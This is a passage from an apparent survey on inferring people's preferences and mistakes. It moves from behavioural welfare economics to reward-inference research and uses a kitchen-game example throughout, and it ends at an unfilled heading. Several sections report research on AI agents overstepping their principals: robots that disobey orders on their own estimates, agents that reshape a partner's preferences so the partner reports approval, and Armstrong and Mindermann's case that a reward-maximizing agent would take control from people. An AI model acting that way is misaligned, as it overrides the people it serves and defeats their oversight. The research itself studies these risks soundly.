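### Choices made without the facts

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) offers a method that relies on choices as far as possible and makes no claim about what the person really wants. Under this method, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available. This must hold under every "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an outside planner considers irrelevant to it, such as which option is the default. Suppose the screen sometimes lists the onion recipe first and sometimes the tomato recipe. A player who cooks the tomato recipe either way has unambiguously chosen it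 over the onion recipe. If the player cooks whichever recipe is listed first, the method doesn't rank the two.

Bernheim and Rangel then allow the planner to discard "suspect" choices, which people make while misperceiving their options. The person may have been inattentive, forgotten something, or forecast the results wrongly. The planner needs evidence of the misperception other than the choices. In one of their examples, a person picks x after hearing the options described aloud, but picks y when part of the description is in writing. If the person had to read that part in a dark room, the planner should respect the choice of x. Often a simple test of the person's knowledge would be enough evidence.

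A mistake, then, is a choice made in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in non-suspect ones. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. When the same visitors attend to the traffic, they wait for it to pass.

A choice in the kitchen is a mistake only if it meets both halves of the definition. A player who never read the recipes is badly informed, but if they would still fetch tomatoes after reading them, they have made no mistake. The agent also can't identify mistakes just by counting choices, and Bernheim and Rangel warn against relying on what someone usually chooses, because the person may understand the options only in a rare condition. If a player took tomatoes ten times with the recipes hidden and an onion the one time the recipes were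 visible, the onion is better evidence of what they want.

Some conflicts between choices still remain. A player may say before the game that they want to cook onions, then want tomatoes halfway through, with the same facts in mind both times. The agent could ask which choice they endorse, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that the answer is another choice, made at a particular moment, and has no special authority over the others. Bernheim and Rangel would leave such a case undecided. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) later proposed revised premises for conventional welfare economics, meant to withstand the challenges from behavioural economics, and derived a welfare framework from them.

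### The informed-choice test

If a mistake is a choice that the person would not repeat knowing the facts, the agent can supply the facts and see whether the choice changes. The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody present can warn him. A "soft" paternalist would hold him back just long enough to learn whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, they must let him. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's version allows intervening to inform people or to point out flaws in their reasoning, but whatever they then voluntarily choose must be respected.

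To apply the test, the kitchen agent would pick a fact that would make choosing tomatoes a mistake if the player didn't know it, in this case that onion soup is quicker. It would tell the player only that fact and check that the player understood, perhaps by asking which soup takes fewer steps. It would then leave both ingredients within reach and watch the player's next few trips. If the player switches to onions, choosing tomatoes was probably a mistake. If not, the agent would treat the choice as a preference and stop correcting it.

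In the earlier example, the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of a false belief. If the player takes two more tomatoes after learning that onions are quicker, the odds become about 14 to 1 in favour of a preference, a probability of about 93%. Taking two onions instead would raise the probability of a false belief above 99%, and taking one of each would leave the odds at 4 to 1.

The 93% depends heavily on the player taking in the message. If one in five misinformed players doesn't take it in and carries on as before, the same two tomatoes raise the preference to only 54%. The agent should therefore check what the player knows before drawing any conclusion from what they do.

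The player may also take the message as an order. Suppose half of the tomato-lovers would hear "onion soup is quicker" as "cook onions" and comply. After seeing the player use two onions, the agent should then put the probability of a false belief at 89% rather than above 99%. Further onions could not raise it much, because an obedient tomato-lover and a corrected point-seeker would play alike. An agent that ignored obedience would count a successful correction each time it talked someone out of what they wanted. Players would presumably be more likely to obey a machine installed by their employer than one in a game at home.

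The test also does not reveal constraints. A player who cannot reach the onions will fetch tomatoes even when well informed, and so will seem to prefer them. If the agent starts with a 5% probability that the onions are out of reach, and splits the rest 4 to 1 as before, seeing the player fetch two tomatoes after the message raises that 5% to 24%, with the preference at 71%. Bringing more tomatoes would then be wrong about one time in four, when the player may have wanted someone to pass them an onion. The test also covers only the fact that the agent thought to mention. A player who accepts that onions are quicker may still wrongly believe that tomato soup is worth twice as much.

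The wording of a message can influence a choice even when the message is accurate. In Sunstein's example, a patient named Thomas cannot decide whether to have an operation. He agrees to it if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he stands to lose without it, but declines if the doctor recommends against it and stresses what he stands to lose by having it. An agent can likewise tell the player that tomato soup wastes eight steps or that it takes only eight more steps. If the player's choice changes with the wording, it is unclear which choice counts as the informed one.

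### Whether there is an error-free chooser to recover

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, think this difficulty affects the whole approach. They argue that economists who strip out the effects of error to find what a person "really" prefers are assuming that each of us contains a perfectly rational chooser, trapped in a faulty psychological shell. They see no good psychological reason to believe in this chooser.

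One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who received a mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who chose between a mug and cash valued it at $3.12. Already owning a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, so there seems to be a mistake somewhere. But the data don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

They also imagine Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find that this knowledge doesn't determine how to weigh health against enjoyment. If so, he can take whichever is in front, as Joe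 does, without making an error in reasoning. Joe's habit is then not evidence of a mistake, and Joe has no hidden preference for the cafeteria's manager to satisfy.

A player who knows the recipes, cares somewhat about both points and variety, and uses whichever ingredient is nearer may be in Joe's position. The agent could steer them either way, but it could not honestly call the change a correction.

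Infante and colleagues concede that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When several companies sell the same electricity, it is safe to assume that customers would rather pay less, so a customer who picks a more expensive tariff because the pricing is confusing has made a mistake. Here the options can be ranked by price, regardless of anyone's feelings. A player who has said that they care only about points resembles the electricity customer, because the soups can be ranked by points. Someone playing for fun is closer to Joe. The objection is therefore much more damaging to an agent that corrects people playing for fun than to one that helps people reach a stated target.

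The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we don't need an inner chooser to say that health matters more to Joe than sweets. It is enough that Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answer that the regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he had found in the cafeteria that he had brought too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Siding with Joe at the mirror assumes that he reasons correctly there and not in the cafeteria, which was the point in dispute.

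Later defenders have tried other approaches. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases purified preferences on "structural" rationality, meaning that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on flawless reasoning inside the person. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* accepts that people construct many preferences at the moment of choice, gives up purified preferences, and defends a different standard for when someone has chosen badly.

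The informed-choice test requires only that learning a particular fact changes what the player does, not that the player has a complete inner ranking. An agent could present the fact in two opposite wordings, on different occasions, and count choosing tomatoes as a mistake only if the player switches to onions after both. If the player's choice changes with the wording, the agent can reasonably conclude that the player has no settled preference, and therefore that there is no mistake to correct.

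### Approval after the fact

A simpler test is to steer the player to onions and ask afterwards whether they are glad, but the answer is only sometimes informative. In Sunstein's example, a professor named Edna always meant to join her university's retirement plan and was pleased when the university enrolled her automatically. Her approval is informative because it matches what she wanted before anyone steered her.

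Mary is a harder case. Her employer's default puts her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. Had the default been an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have preferred that one. She approves of either outcome, so her approval gives no reason to choose one default over the other. Sunstein accepts this, but holds that the standard still rules out nudges that people dislike afterwards. Beyond that, he thinks someone has to look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when nobody sets a default for them.

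Sugden doubts that later approval is stable even for one person. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks his doctor played down, and wish he had refused. Regret can also change with time. *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* (2007) reports that people who favoured the present over the future regret it at first, but that after enough time, the people with regrets are those who favoured the future. A designer who surveys players a minute after the game and again a year later may get opposite verdicts on the same steering.

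The problem is worse when the steering itself changed what the person wanted, and a machine can plan to do exactly that. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, represent a person's "internal model" by a set of numbers θ, which changes with experience:

θ at the next step = f(θ at the start, everything the person has seen and done so far)

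The robot learns an approximation of f from records of people learning a task, then plans actions that will change θ in ways that earn the robot reward. In their main example, θ is the person's idea of how a robot arm moves, and the robot corrects the person's means by teaching them to control the arm better. But Tian and colleagues also let θ stand for a person's goals or preferences, using the same planning method. If θ were a partner's taste for tomatoes, an agent rewarded by the team score could look for whatever experiences would make the partner content with onions. The partner would then truthfully report being glad, and a designer who measured success by approval could not tell this agent from one that had taught its partner the recipes.

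A designer could partly check for this by randomly assigning players to be steered toward either onions or tomatoes. If nine in ten approve in both groups, their approval doesn't show which way to steer. If the onion group is content and the tomato group complains, their responses are some evidence for steering toward onions, though the steering toward onions may have been more persuasive.

Another option is to get approval beforehand. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that users authorise, to bring their immediate actions into line with their own longer-term goals, from guidance toward goals that someone else defines or enforces for them. Sugden similarly would not call the GPS device paternalistic, because the driver chose to use it. A player who says before the game that they want coaching for points gives the agent a standard that its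 steering could not yet have influenced. This helps only as long as the player can withdraw the request. Otherwise, someone who asked for coaching and then discovered that they enjoy making tomato soup would have to keep cooking onions.

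## Analyses and simulations of a wrong model of the person

An agent's assumptions about how people err will be at least partly wrong. Researchers have mostly used simulations to study the harm this causes, because they know what a simulated person wants. With real people, they would first have to infer the goal, using the kind of assumption they were trying to check.

### Simulated people with known biases

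Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, built their simulated people by damaging the standard recipe for perfect planning, the Bellman update. It works out the value V(s) of a situation s from the situations that could follow it:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γ × V(s′))

For each action a, the planner adds the immediate reward r to the value of each situation s′ that could follow, and weights the result by the probability P. It then keeps the best action. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Repeating the update until the values settle gives the best plan.

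Each bias alters one piece of this formula. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives noisy rationality. Changing P produces optimists, pessimists, and people who think they control chance events. Distorting r produces people who feel losses more sharply than gains. Replacing the running total of reward with its peak produces people who care only about the best moment. Short-sighted people have a low γ or stop the update after a few rounds. Another variant discounts the near future steeply and the distant future mildly.

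Chan and colleagues put these people in 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible rewards. An observer who knew the exact bias and its strength watched up to 30 steps and inferred the reward with Bayes' rule. For every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses, the observer inferred the reward better from a person with some strength of that bias than from a perfectly rational person.

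Perfect play can hide a goal because the same plan may be best for many goals. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and an observer had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight. Those who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The probability the observer gave to the true weight had a geometric average of 50% after watching a three-step planner, 44% after a five-step planner, and 25%, no better than guessing, after a seven-step planner.

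### A walker who looks only a few steps ahead

The same study includes a five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two prizes, each worth between 0 and 4. Suppose the far prize is worth 4 and the near one is worth either 1 or 0. A far-sighted walker detours around a hole to the far prize in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the path what the near prize is worth. A walker who looks only five steps ahead heads for the near prize only if it is worth 1. An observer who knows about the five-step limit can therefore learn more from the short-sighted walker, even though that walker plans worse.

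Chan and colleagues show a walker who looks at most four steps ahead and goes to the near prize because the far one is out of view. An observer who assumes the walker is rational apart from ordinary noise would expect that path only if the near prize were worth about as much to the walker as the far one, or more.

An invented example shows how wrong the observer can be. Suppose the far prize is really worth 4 and the near one 1, but the observer thinks it equally likely that both are worth 1, or that the far prize is worth 1 and the near one 4. If we ignore the effort of walking and set β = 2, a noisily rational walker would choose the near prize 0.2%, 50% and 99.8% of the time in these three cases, respectively. After one walk to the near prize, the observer's probability for the true case falls from 33% to under 0.2%, and after a second it falls to about five in a million. An observer who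 knew about the short horizon would expect the same walk in all three cases and would stay at 33%.

An observer using the noisy model mistakes a limit on the walker's foresight for evidence about what the walker wants, and seeing more walks only makes the observer more confident in that mistake. In the random worlds and the driving task, treating biased people as noisily rational harmed inference far more than any difference between one bias and another. Chan and colleagues conclude that an observer may do better to skip the inference and keep the starting probabilities.

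They also found that a roughly correct model often helps. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than one who assumed noise, and so did an observer who confused two forms of short-sightedness. In the kitchen, a player who stands beside the tomatoes and plans only two moves ahead will pick one up, however much they want points. An agent that allows for short-sightedness, even imprecisely, has a reason to doubt that this player likes tomatoes.

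### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Modeling a short-sighted person as noisy is a large mistake. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small mistake about the person leads to only a small mistake about the reward. They measured the mistake about the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the person's probability of taking each action with the model's and is zero when the two match.

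Their first theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any model and any set of observations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and who is most likely to take just the observed actions, but whose real reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

In the paper's example, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and a number θ describes which end they prefer. The dial could be the amount of salt in a soup. Someone with θ close to 0 likes very little salt but greatly overrates a very narrow range of settings around 1. The range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly departs from the model. An observer who sees only one choice, a setting of 1, infers that θ is about 1 and is wrong by nearly the whole range.

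The second theorem gives a condition that rules this person out. Take any one action and plot the logarithm of its probability against θ. If the curve bends downward everywhere, with a curvature of at least c, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

where the divergence is an average over the situations the person actually gets into. With plenty of data, the reason is simple. The inferred θ fits the behaviour better, under the wrong model, than the true θ does, and the curvature means that the fit must improve a lot if the two are far apart. But no model can predict the person better than their own policy, so the improvement cannot exceed the divergence.

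The two theorems are compatible because the salt-hater breaks the condition. As θ falls, a setting of 1 becomes steadily less likely, then suddenly more likely again once θ is below 0.001. The first theorem also lets an adversary fit the quirk to the observations, while the second averages over everything the person might do, and those choices would rarely land in the sliver. A small modelling error is therefore most dangerous when people's choices change erratically with what they want, or when the agent judges from very few choices. The condition can also fail in ordinary tasks, such as Hong and colleagues' three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move if a prize is worth less than 4 or more than 6, but not in between.

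The guarantee is narrower than it looks. It assumes that the data would settle the reward if the observer had the right model, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. The multiplier can also be enormous. For a person with a false belief about how the world responds, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (size of the false belief)

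With the values from one of the paper's experiments (five actions, a top reward of 3 and γ of 0.98), the multiplier is 75,000. The formula guarantees that the error disappears as the false belief does, but it is not informative about a moderately mistaken person.

The experiments are more reassuring. In three small grids, simulated people either underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction or were short-sighted, and the error in the inferred reward rose no faster than the error in the observer's model of the person. Hong and colleagues then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An observer that assumed near-perfect piloting misjudged where the pad was, and the error shrank as the researchers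 blended more of the imitating program into the observer's model. But the observer had to infer only one number, and none of the players had a private reason to land somewhere else.

Improving the model of the person may not help the robot, even when the upper limit on the error shrinks. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) used records of 60 people crossing a grid with tiles of three colours, each colour either safe or costly. Some people played only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would study their path, so they might cross several safe colours to show that those colours were safe. When people were not teaching, a robot that assumed they were did worse than one that assumed they were playing only for points. When people were teaching, it did no better, although the teaching model predicted their moves more accurately.

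They also construct a case where the model that predicts a person's actions more accurately infers their goals less accurately. In a kitchen version of the case, onion-lovers make three trips, fetching two onions and a plate, and tomato-lovers make six, fetching four tomatoes and two plates. One model has all these frequencies right, while a second wrongly has tomato-lovers fetching plates on two trips in three instead of one. When someone fetches a plate, the accurate model makes the two kinds of player equally likely, but the second favours a tomato-lover by 2 to 1, which matches the record. This happens because the robot starts with even odds, although tomato-lovers make twice as many trips, and the second model's error offsets that mistake. A designer who corrects an agent's assumptions one at a time can therefore make its inferences worse along the way.

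### Options the person never had

An agent with an accurate model of how people choose can still misjudge a player's preferences if it is wrong about which options the player had. Suppose the onions are on a shelf the player cannot reach, but the agent assumes the player can take either onions or tomatoes. The agent starts with even odds on which one the player prefers and uses β = 2. After the player takes three tomatoes, the agent is 99.8% sure that the player prefers tomatoes. Had it known that the onions were out of reach, it would have expected a tomato every time under either preference, and its odds would still be even.

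Freedman and colleagues, whose peanut shopper example illustrates the same error, tested the error in four simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best path from their own choice set, and a robot interpreted the pick using a different set. The table shows the robot's average regret, which is how much less of the person's real reward it earned than a robot that knew the right choice set. A negative number means the mistake happened to help. The "best option" is the best path in either set.

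| Class | Choice set the robot assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most of these mistakes did not change what the robot did. The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Gains and losses cancel on average if the person would pick the same thing from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. They may not cancel if a designer always errs in the same direction.

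The unreachable onions belong to class B2. The severe class is B3, where one case reached a regret of 24.7. In Freedman and colleagues' example, the person has only two paths, both bad, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set of options leaves out the worse path and includes shorter paths with less lava that the person could not take. The person's choice is the worst in that set, so the robot concludes that the person likes lava and long paths. In the kitchen, a player might have to choose between fetching tomatoes and standing idle. An agent that leaves out idling and adds onions will see the player fetch tomatoes, the slowest option it knows of, and may conclude that the player wants fewer points.

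A designer can catch some of these errors. If the person does something outside the agent's assumed choice set, that set must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that the agent then fall back on a safe default. This check would miss the error in the high-shelf example, because the assumed choice set already included taking a tomato.

### Assuming that the person could do less

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err toward a large choice set, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring toward a small one. In their example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright. The controls are hard to use, and the person's best attempt spills three quarters of the cup. If the robot assumes the person could have spilled nothing, it infers that they wanted to spill coffee.

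Jonnavittula and Losey prove that when a person always picks the best path they can manage, a robot that assumes too large a choice set may become certain of the wrong reward. If the set is too small, the robot will at worst learn nothing. The robot also can't wait for the person to show everything they can do, because people who are trying to teach avoid their worst options. For example, if someone can either tilt a cup or flip it over, and β is 5, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations.

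Their robot instead generates its own alternatives to the path the person showed: versions with small random errors, fewer joystick commands, or steadier commands. In the coffee example, these versions spill more than the person did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. Ten students tested the method on three tasks with deliberately awkward controls. It recovered their goals more accurately than a robot that assumed they could do anything and one that considered only random errors. However, the researchers had set the goals, so the study does not show how the method treats someone who means to tilt the cup.

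The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. Jonnavittula and Losey compare choice sets that are simply too large or too small, whereas Freedman and colleagues are mainly worried about sets that include options the person lacks and also omit ones the person has. Adding imaginary options made Freedman's robot do worse only when the person lacked the best option, as the joystick user does. A small choice set therefore suits a partner who may be struggling with the controls, and a large one is fairly safe for a partner who can do whatever the agent can. In the kitchen, though, an agent that assumes a small set will keep offering onions to a player who could reach them all along and can't stand them. The agent would learn more by putting one onion within reach than by making either assumption.

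### False beliefs about how the world responds

A person may have every option available and still be wrong about what the options do. Early work on this, including that of Reddy and colleagues, built the false belief into the model of the person. A 2020 paper by Gong and Zhang showed that an agent that ignores such beliefs can infer the opposite of what a person prefers. These methods assumed that people's beliefs about a task shape the feedback they give. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reported a randomized trial of that assumption with 211 people.

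The participants helped an elf plan a route past cliffs to a cookie. Some saw grassy ground and others saw ice. A message then told them either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped toward the cliffs. The goal stayed the same, and the participants never saw the elf walk, so they could not correct their beliefs about the ground from experience. They rated how likely the elf was to slip, then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a new shape, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to plan again.

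People who read the danger message favoured routes farther from the cliffs. Shaheen and colleagues estimate that the change in belief accounted for a shift of 0.59 standard deviations on grass (95% interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 on ice (0.15 to 0.55). The slipping ratings did not explain a further shift of 0.48 on grass and 0.66 on ice. Some participants may have treated the message as a hint about what to do, or the single rating may have missed part of what they believed. Because the trial randomized the messages but not the beliefs, the message's overall effect is more certain than the share due to belief.

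The researchers found no evidence that the effect differed between the three kinds of feedback, so an agent may not avoid the problem by asking the person instead of watching them. If a player wrongly thinks the floor by the onions is slippery, they will fetch tomatoes, choose the tomato plan when asked, and redirect the agent when it heads for the onions. Agreement between the three would look like strong evidence that the player prefers tomatoes. Marklund and Van Roy's clips avoid part of this problem because they show what happened, whereas the elf's routes were only plans. The messages in the trial were blunt and most real misunderstandings are subtler, so the effect may be a different size outside the trial.

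Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, add beliefs about the agent itself to the list of things a person can be wrong about. Their example is a choice between a quick road along a cliff and a slow one inland. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may go over the edge if it drives imperfectly. A common model of such judgements assumes that people rate each step as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace that assumption with whatever the person expects the agent to do, and report that changing people's expectations changed their preferences. A player might likewise send the agent for tomatoes because they expect it to block the onion aisle, and the agent could change the player's mind by staying out of the way.

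People can also misjudge what the agent has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents this by assigning, for each possible observation, the probabilities a person would give to the events that could have produced it. The agent then treats the person's rating as a judgment of the events they believe happened. If a player finds an empty pot and complains because they think the agent threw the soup away, the complaint isn't evidence that the player objects to serving soup.

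The agent may be the one with the false belief. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) splits the error in a learned reward into sampling error and error from the agent's inaccurate model of the world. Collecting more of a person's comparisons reduces only the sampling error, so the agent also needs a better model to reduce the rest. An agent that is wrong about the distances in the kitchen can misread a player who knows them, however many choices it observes.

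## Models of when overriding a person helps and when it harms

Even if an agent's model of its partner may be wrong, it has to choose between steering and standing aside. The simplest way to choose is to compare the stakes. Suppose that steering the player toward onions gains the player 1 if the tomatoes were an error and costs the player L if they were a preference, while standing aside changes nothing. If p is the probability of an error, steering pays on average when

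p × 1 > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as L < p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds of an error. In the earlier example, the designer's guess about the players put those odds at 4 to 1 in favour of an error, so steering is worthwhile only if L is below 4. After the informed-choice test shifts the odds to 14 to 1 in favour of a preference, L has to be below 1/14, or about 0.07.

Both stakes have to be measured by the player's own goals. An onion soup raises the team score whether or not the player wanted it, so if the stakes are measured by that score, L is negative and steering always seems to help.

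The rule also covers only the explanations that the agent considers. If its hypothesis space has no place for a liking for tomatoes, the agent gives that liking a probability of zero, and steering seems to pay however large L is. And the rule ignores the possibility that people mind being controlled, even by an agent that is right. If being steered costs the player C in either case, the condition becomes

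L < (p − C) / (1 − p)

With p at 0.8 and C at 0.5, the limit on L falls from 4 to 1.5. Once C reaches 0.8, steering cannot produce a net gain unless the player would benefit from it even if the tomatoes were a preference.

### A robot that may disobey orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot explicit orders. In each round, the person orders one of several actions, and the robot either takes it or takes another. The person's reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as how many steps it takes and which ingredient it brings. The person knows the weights, but the robot has to estimate them from the orders. The person is noisily rational, so they sometimes give an order that isn't the best one for their own goals.

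Two quantities describe the robot:

obedience = probability that the robot does what the person ordered

autonomy advantage = average reward from what the robot does − average reward from what the person ordered

A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. A robot must sometimes disobey orders to do better than it would by always following them.

The simulated people in the study have a β of 2, but Milli and colleagues divide by β where the formula used so far multiplies by it, so their 2 is equivalent to 0.5 here. That value describes a rather careless person. Suppose such a person orders an onion or a tomato on each trip, and values the one they prefer at 1 and the other at 0. They order the one they prefer 62% of the time, so a robot that always obeys gets them an average of 0.62 per trip. A robot that has worked out the preference from many orders can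 bring the right ingredient every time and get them 1. Its autonomy advantage is 0.38 and its obedience is 62%.

Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot has the right model and the right starting probabilities, acting on its best estimate of the weights never does worse on average than blind obedience, and does strictly better unless the person is perfectly rational. The robot can always obey, and it departs from an order only when it expects another action to do better. With a correct model, those expectations are right on average. Careless people eventually gain the most from such a robot, but they wait longest for the gain because their orders reveal less about what they want.

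The player gains only when their order is disobeyed. In the example, they receive something other than what they ordered on 38% of trips and gain 1 each time, so the arrangement suits them only if their dislike of being overruled amounts to less than 1 per occasion.

### Missing and extra features

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a wrong model by removing some features or adding irrelevant ones. In their simulations, the robot chose among 10 actions with 10 features each. The program drew new features at random at every step, and new weights for every simulated person. The robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, picking those that made the orders so far most probable.

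A robot whose model was missing features obeyed less than it would have with the right model. Its autonomy advantage could fall below zero, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra features obeyed more than it would have with the right model, and its advantage stayed positive.

Suppose, for example, that the only feature in a kitchen robot's model is the length of a trip, and the player can order trips of 10, 15 or 20 steps. A player who values speed would want the 10-step trip and one who wants a long walk would want the 20-step trip, but no weight on length makes the 15-step trip the best. The robot therefore never carries out that order, however often the player repeats it. With one feature and ten actions, it would refuse eight of the ten orders. Each added feature, even an irrelevant one, gives the robot more ways to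 explain an order.

Seeing more orders doesn't help a robot whose model lacks the feature the player cares about. Suppose the onions and tomatoes swap places at random, the player likes tomatoes, and the robot's model still contains only distance. The tomatoes are nearer on half of the trips, so the player's orders show no consistent preference for near or far. Whatever the robot infers about distance, it brings tomatoes half of the time and earns 0.5 per trip. Obeying would earn 0.62, so the autonomy advantage stays at −0.12 however many orders the robot sees.

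*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) follows the simulated robots over time. After 10 steps, both kinds of wrong model did some harm. The robots with extra features were too obedient and let through errors they could have caught, but this loss had disappeared after 100 steps. The robots with missing features kept wrongly correcting the person. A robot with an incomplete model of someone's preferences will therefore continue to take worse actions some of the time, indefinitely.

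Suppose a person values several things that compete for a limited resource, such as time, and a system keeps optimizing a reward that counts only some of them. The thesis proves that if the system settles on a final state, everything the reward omits will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could trade some of it for a little more of something the reward counts. For example, an agent rewarded only for soups would give up all the variety the player values to make one more soup.

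An error about β matters less in this model. A robot that uses maximum likelihood takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, because changing β only scales all the estimated weights by the same factor. A robot that also uses starting probabilities is more sensitive to β, and it disobeys too often if it underestimates how reliable the person is. An agent that attributes the tomatoes to carelessness will therefore also give too little weight to what the player tells it later.

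### A trial period of obedience

Milli and colleagues propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. The method relies on the fact that a maximum-likelihood robot obeys the first order it receives whenever some set of weights would make that order the best one. If the model contains the right features, such weights should exist for nearly every order.

The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever they are. For each one, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have followed the order based on that estimate. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it starts to act on its own estimates. Otherwise, it treats its model as incomplete and keeps obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this check earned more than a robot without it when features were missing from the model, and just as much when no features were missing.

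The detector works better when many features are missing than when few are. With ten actions and nine of the ten features, any given order is the best one under some set of weights, so the detector misses the absent feature. This matters little when all ten features count about equally, as they did on average in the simulations, but it matters a lot when the missing feature is the one the person cares about most.

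The detector would also fail in the two-ingredient kitchen. A robot whose model contains only distance can explain an order for the nearer ingredient as a preference for a shorter walk, and an order for the farther one as a preference for a longer walk. Each order passes on its own, although no single preference about distance explains all ten. The robot would finish its trial period and begin to overrule the player who likes tomatoes. Testing how well one set of weights fits all ten orders might catch this, but the test would have to distinguish a missing feature from a careless player. Later researchers tried other detectors on physical robots.

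### Taking control for the person's own good

Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding by its result. An agent's action overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour has high regret by that reward function. This differs from ordinary speech, where an agent overrides someone by replacing or blocking what they chose or ordered. One of their examples is a manipulative advertisement. People buy the product, and a system that learns from their purchases infers that they like it. An informative advertisement may lead to the same purchase without overriding anyone, because the purchase serves the buyer.

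Suppose the agent blocks the tomatoes until a player who likes them gives up and fetches onions from then on. The player now walks to the onions without prompting but does badly by their own preferences, so the agent has overridden them. An agent can apply this definition only if it already knows the person's reward.

It also has no natural baseline. An agent that does nothing while a misinformed player fetches tomatoes leaves the player with high regret too, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that failing to help can count as overriding.

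They then extend the case for disobedience to an agent that knows what a player wants and can change how the player behaves. An imperfect player earns less than the maximum reward, but would earn all of it if the agent made them pursue the same goal perfectly. An agent that maximizes the player's reward would therefore make this change whenever it could. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the "darker side" of the argument by Milli and colleagues: a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from irrational people.

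Even a perfectly rational player isn't safe if the agent can change what the player pursues. Suppose the player earns 0.600 when left alone. The agent could instead make the player pursue something very easy to get, at a cost of only 0.002 by the player's original reward. If the agent gives a 1% probability to the view that the new pursuit is what counts after the change, and the player would then earn 1, the change is worth

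0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.598 = 0.602

This is slightly more than leaving the player alone. The agent has gained by choosing a want that it can easily satisfy.

These arguments assume that taking control does not in itself harm the person. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not capture "self-determination". Even the agent that turned its partner into a perfect pursuer of the partner's own goal would be acceptable under their definition, because the partner's regret would be zero. A designer who objects to that result has to include C in the reward, but is unlikely to learn how large C is from the person's behaviour in the kitchen.

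### Machines that serve a goal only the person knows

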